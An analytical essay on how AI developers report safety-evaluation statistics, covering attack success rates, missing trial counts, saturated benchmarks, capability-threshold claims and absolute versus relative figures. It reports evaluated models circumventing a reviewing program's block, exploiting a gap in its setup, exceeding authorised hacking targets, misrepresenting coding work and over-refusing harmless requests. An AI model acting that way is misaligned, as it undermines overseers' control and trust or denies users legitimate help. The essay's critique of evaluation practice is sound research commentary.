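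Anthropic also reports the success of these attacks both per attempt and per scenario, which can give very different impressions. In coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, at least one succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. For Claude Mythos 5, an added safeguard lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11. A reader who saw only one of those two results would think the evidence on the safeguard was clearer than it was.

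### Zeros in OpenAI's card

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but its table of misaligned behaviour in simulated workplaces lists rates without counts. GPT-6 Astra's rate of service disruption is 0.0% in the basic setup and 0.3% when the model also receives a policy telling it when to ask for the user's approval. Without the counts, readers can't tell whether the policy made the model slightly worse or the difference is due to chance.

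The other entries suggest a sample size of about 310 trials per model. With the policy, the four models' rates are 0.6%, 0.3%, 1.0% and 0.3%, which would fit two, one, three and one failures. If that guess is right, Astra's 0.3% is a single failure, which is too little evidence for any conclusion about the policy. A report should state the number of trials so that readers don't have to infer it from rounded percentages.

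The size of a reported gain also depends on what counts as a failure. One of OpenAI's tests begins just after a reviewing program has blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol, working at maximum effort, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup. GPT-6 Astra did neither. The improvement is from 5% to zero if any attempt to get around the refusal counts as a failure, and from 0.3% to zero if only exploiting the gap counts.

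OpenAI qualified the result of its hacking trap in the card, but not beside the figures on the launch page. The card states that a rate of zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary", because the test involved only two planted services in unusually hard tasks. The launch page says that the earlier model went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and the new one in 0%, with no counts beside the figures. The card gives 55.4% for the earlier model at maximum effort. The launch page should include the caution too, because far more people will read it than the card.

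### Harder tests and retired ones

A developer can keep using a test after its model scores near the maximum. In February, Anthropic called its basic harmlessness tests nearly saturated but kept them as an alarm, since a large drop would still be visible. That is sensible, because a test that can no longer show improvement can still reveal a serious mistake in training.

To look for smaller differences, Anthropic generated 140,000 new prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. It made the harmful requests less explicit and surrounded the harmless ones with elaborate justifications, such as a student's account of a thesis. The new prompts were all in English, so the fairest comparison is with the English results on the original test:

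| Model | Harmful responses per 1,000, original | Harmful responses per 1,000, new | Mistaken refusals per 1,000, original | Mistaken refusals per 1,000, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 0.4 | 85.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 0.4 | 60.1 |

The less explicit harmful requests were hardly more difficult than the originals, and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on them. The new set left out one topic, explosives, which may explain some of the change. Scores stayed near the maximum even though the new set had many more prompts and was meant to be harder.

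On the original test, Sonnet 4.5 mistakenly refused about a ninth as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.6. On the new test, it mistakenly refused about 200 times as many as Opus 4.6, because it treated a detailed justification as a sign of deceit. Someone who relied on Sonnet 4.5's near-zero refusal rate on the original test would have chosen the wrong model for users who explain their requests at length.

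With 70,000 harmful prompts, Anthropic could also detect very small differences. Opus 4.5 gave one fewer harmful response per thousand than Opus 4.6, and the difference was statistically significant. Anthropic reports this but adds that its reviewers found no meaningful difference in safety. It is good practice to report statistical significance and practical importance separately, because a large enough test will make almost any difference significant.

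Eventually a test may no longer be worth running. Anthropic has retired a prompt-injection benchmark on which its models had been at or near the maximum for several releases. The replacement covers more realistic tasks, and Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within one, ten or fifteen attempts. With Opus 5, this chance fell from 0.5% to 0.2% for one attempt and from 5.5% to 2.0% for fifteen. Both reductions are around 60%, but the fifteen-attempt rates are further from zero and so easier to measure. OpenAI has dropped two saturated prompt-injection tests of its own, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis keeps a list of legacy benchmarks.

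A test may need replacing long before scores approach 100%, because the highest attainable score may be well below that. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, its benchmark of medical conversations, is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models, although GPT-6 Astra scores only 58.3 out of 100. The company recommends a version for clinicians, which it has found predicts other results better. Astra gained 4.2 points on that version and 1.3 on the original.

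Replacement tests can exaggerate progress. OpenAI built its harder safety benchmarks around real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and its jailbreak prompts come from programs instructed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the earlier models' scores. Suppose an old model fails only on requests disguised as fiction, and a new one fails equally often but only on requests disguised as homework. A test made from the old model's failures would show a large improvement even though the overall failure rate had not changed. OpenAI partly guards against a related problem by taking half of its jailbreak prompts from an attacking program that it did not use in training, but that program also targeted earlier models.

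### Bounds, costs and a last test passed

When no harder test is ready, a tester can report a lower bound. METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of at least 16 hours. A set of tasks can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks, so readers could mistake a single number for the limit of the model's ability. The drawback of a lower bound is that two models with the same one may differ greatly in ability.

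A report can also state the cost of reaching a fixed score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Cost can keep falling when scores are near the maximum, and it matters to anyone who pays for the system or worries about who can afford a dangerous one. But it can't show whether the best models have become more reliable, so a report should also state the failure rate.

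*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The report also states the conditions that made the task easier: the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The success rate can no longer separate the two models, but comparing their time or cost, or testing them on an actively defended network, still could.

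### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A ceiling causes a different problem when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The developer usually argues that anyone with the ability could pass a certain easier test, and that the model fails it. Once the model passes, this argument no longer works. The model may still lack the ability, since the test was easier than the real thing, but the developer now needs other evidence to show that.

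One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company who works remotely. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and in February Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The company still concluded that the model was below the threshold, but it relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex projects and on a survey of 16 staff.

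None of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools. Some thought it already could with powerful enough software built around it. The model more than doubled its usual performance on one of the tests when run with an experimental setup, which lends this view some support. The staff presumably knew the model well, so their opinion is evidence. But 16 employees of the developer are a small group with a stake in the answer, and outsiders can't check their impressions the way they can check a score.

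The same difficulty appears in later cards. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new biological weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In July, it judged that Opus 5 could not either, partly because Mythos 5 seemed stronger in this area. The two models were comparable on the automated tests, and Opus 5 was slightly ahead on some, so Anthropic relied on additional evidence to rank Mythos 5 higher. The July judgment is therefore only as secure as the June one, which Anthropic had described as less clear than its earlier ones.

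In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training scored high enough on a simulated online influence campaign to fall within the range for one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. This seems a fair description of the evidence, but it leaves open what Anthropic should do. "Inconclusive" should not be taken to mean "safe", because if a test can return only "below the threshold" or "inconclusive", no result could serve as a warning.

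OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) makes the role of each test in its biology and hacking chapters easier to find by separating the tests that OpenAI used to assess a danger threshold from those it includes for information. A natural next step would be to state, before testing, which results would rule out an ability and which would only remove a reason for confidence.

Results for safeguards need a similar label. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of that model's biological risks. In a test about evading screening, every variant refused every request when all the production safeguards were on, but an early variant rarely refused when the separate biological filters were off. After learning of this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. A report covering only the production system would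 have shown a perfect record throughout and would not have revealed that one of its layers was blocking almost nothing. The perfect score after the update is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI knew which test had exposed the problem.

### Giving absolute and relative figures together

The text of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card describes several improvements only as ratios. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra, and failed to disclose that a search tool was broken ten times as often. In a simulation of OpenAI's own coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. Without the underlying rates, a reader can't tell how many failures these ratios represent.

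*Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl et al., 2011) reviewed experiments on how people respond to such figures in medicine. People judged the same benefit to be larger, and found it more persuasive, when they saw a relative reduction instead of an absolute one. They understood the two formats about equally well, so better understanding of one does not explain the difference in persuasion. The experiments concerned treatments, but there is little reason to expect readers of system cards to respond differently.

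The CONSORT guidelines, which many medical journals ask researchers to follow when reporting randomised trials, recommend giving both the absolute and the relative effect for any outcome that either happens or doesn't. AI developers could easily do the same. OpenAI's result for indirect prompt injection, a rise in robustness from 96.23% to 99.79%, would become "from 37.7 successful attacks per thousand to 2.1, a reduction of 94%". Readers could then see both how many attacks get through and how much of the original problem remains.

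*STREAM* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers from AI models, asks developers to describe how they built the test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability, how certain the results are, and how the results affect the conclusion about risk. The American standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. A report of zero failures should state which of the two it describes.

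### One result reported in full

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new version of a model on the same 1,000 harmful requests. The old version produces three harmful responses and the new one produces none. The table compares a full report of this invented test with a misleading one.

| Item | Full report | Misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 3 of 1,000 before, 0 of 1,000 after | Omitted |
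| Harm rates | 0.3% before, 0.0% after | "Zero harmful responses" |
| Absolute change | 3 fewer per 1,000 requests | Omitted |
| Relative change | 100% of observed failures, of which there were three | "A 100% reduction in harm" |
| 95% intervals | Old version 0.06% to 0.87%, new version 0% to 0.37% | Omitted |
| Interval for the change | From 9 fewer harmful responses per 1,000 to 1 more | Omitted |
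| Known test errors | The grader missed 2 of 40 responses known to be harmful; reviewers confirmed the three failures | Omitted |
| Mistaken refusals | 12 of 1,000 harmless requests before, 13 after | Omitted |
| Likeness to real use | Single requests in English, all openly harmful, without production safeguards | "Ready for your customers" |
| Claim supported | The new version's harm rate on requests like these is probably below 0.4% | "Our safest model yet" |

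The first two quotations in the misleading report are accurate, since there were zero harmful responses and the reduction was 100%. But a reader would conclude that the new version is safer and never does harm, and the test supports neither conclusion. A fall from three failures to none could easily be luck, which is why the interval for the change includes a small increase.

The grader's errors make little difference here. If the grader misses 5% of harmful responses, the upper end of the new version's interval rises only from 0.37% to 0.39%. The error rate still belongs in the report, because readers can't tell that it is too small to matter unless they see it. The line about refusals rules out the simplest explanation for a lower harm rate, which is that the new version refuses more requests.

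Describing the prompts helps readers see that the results may not apply to people who write different ones. Ordinary users may get harmful responses from either version far less than 0.3% of the time, and determined attackers may get them far more often. A developer that wants to make claims about either group needs a test with prompts like that group's.

The full report should also include the number of runs, the settings, the version of the test and whether any of the prompts had appeared in training. If the developer had trained the new version on the three requests that the old one failed, a second run with no failures would show only that the model had learned those three answers.

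The developer can still claim an improvement later. If the true harm rate fell from 0.3% to 0.1%, a test with about 7,800 separate prompts for each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.
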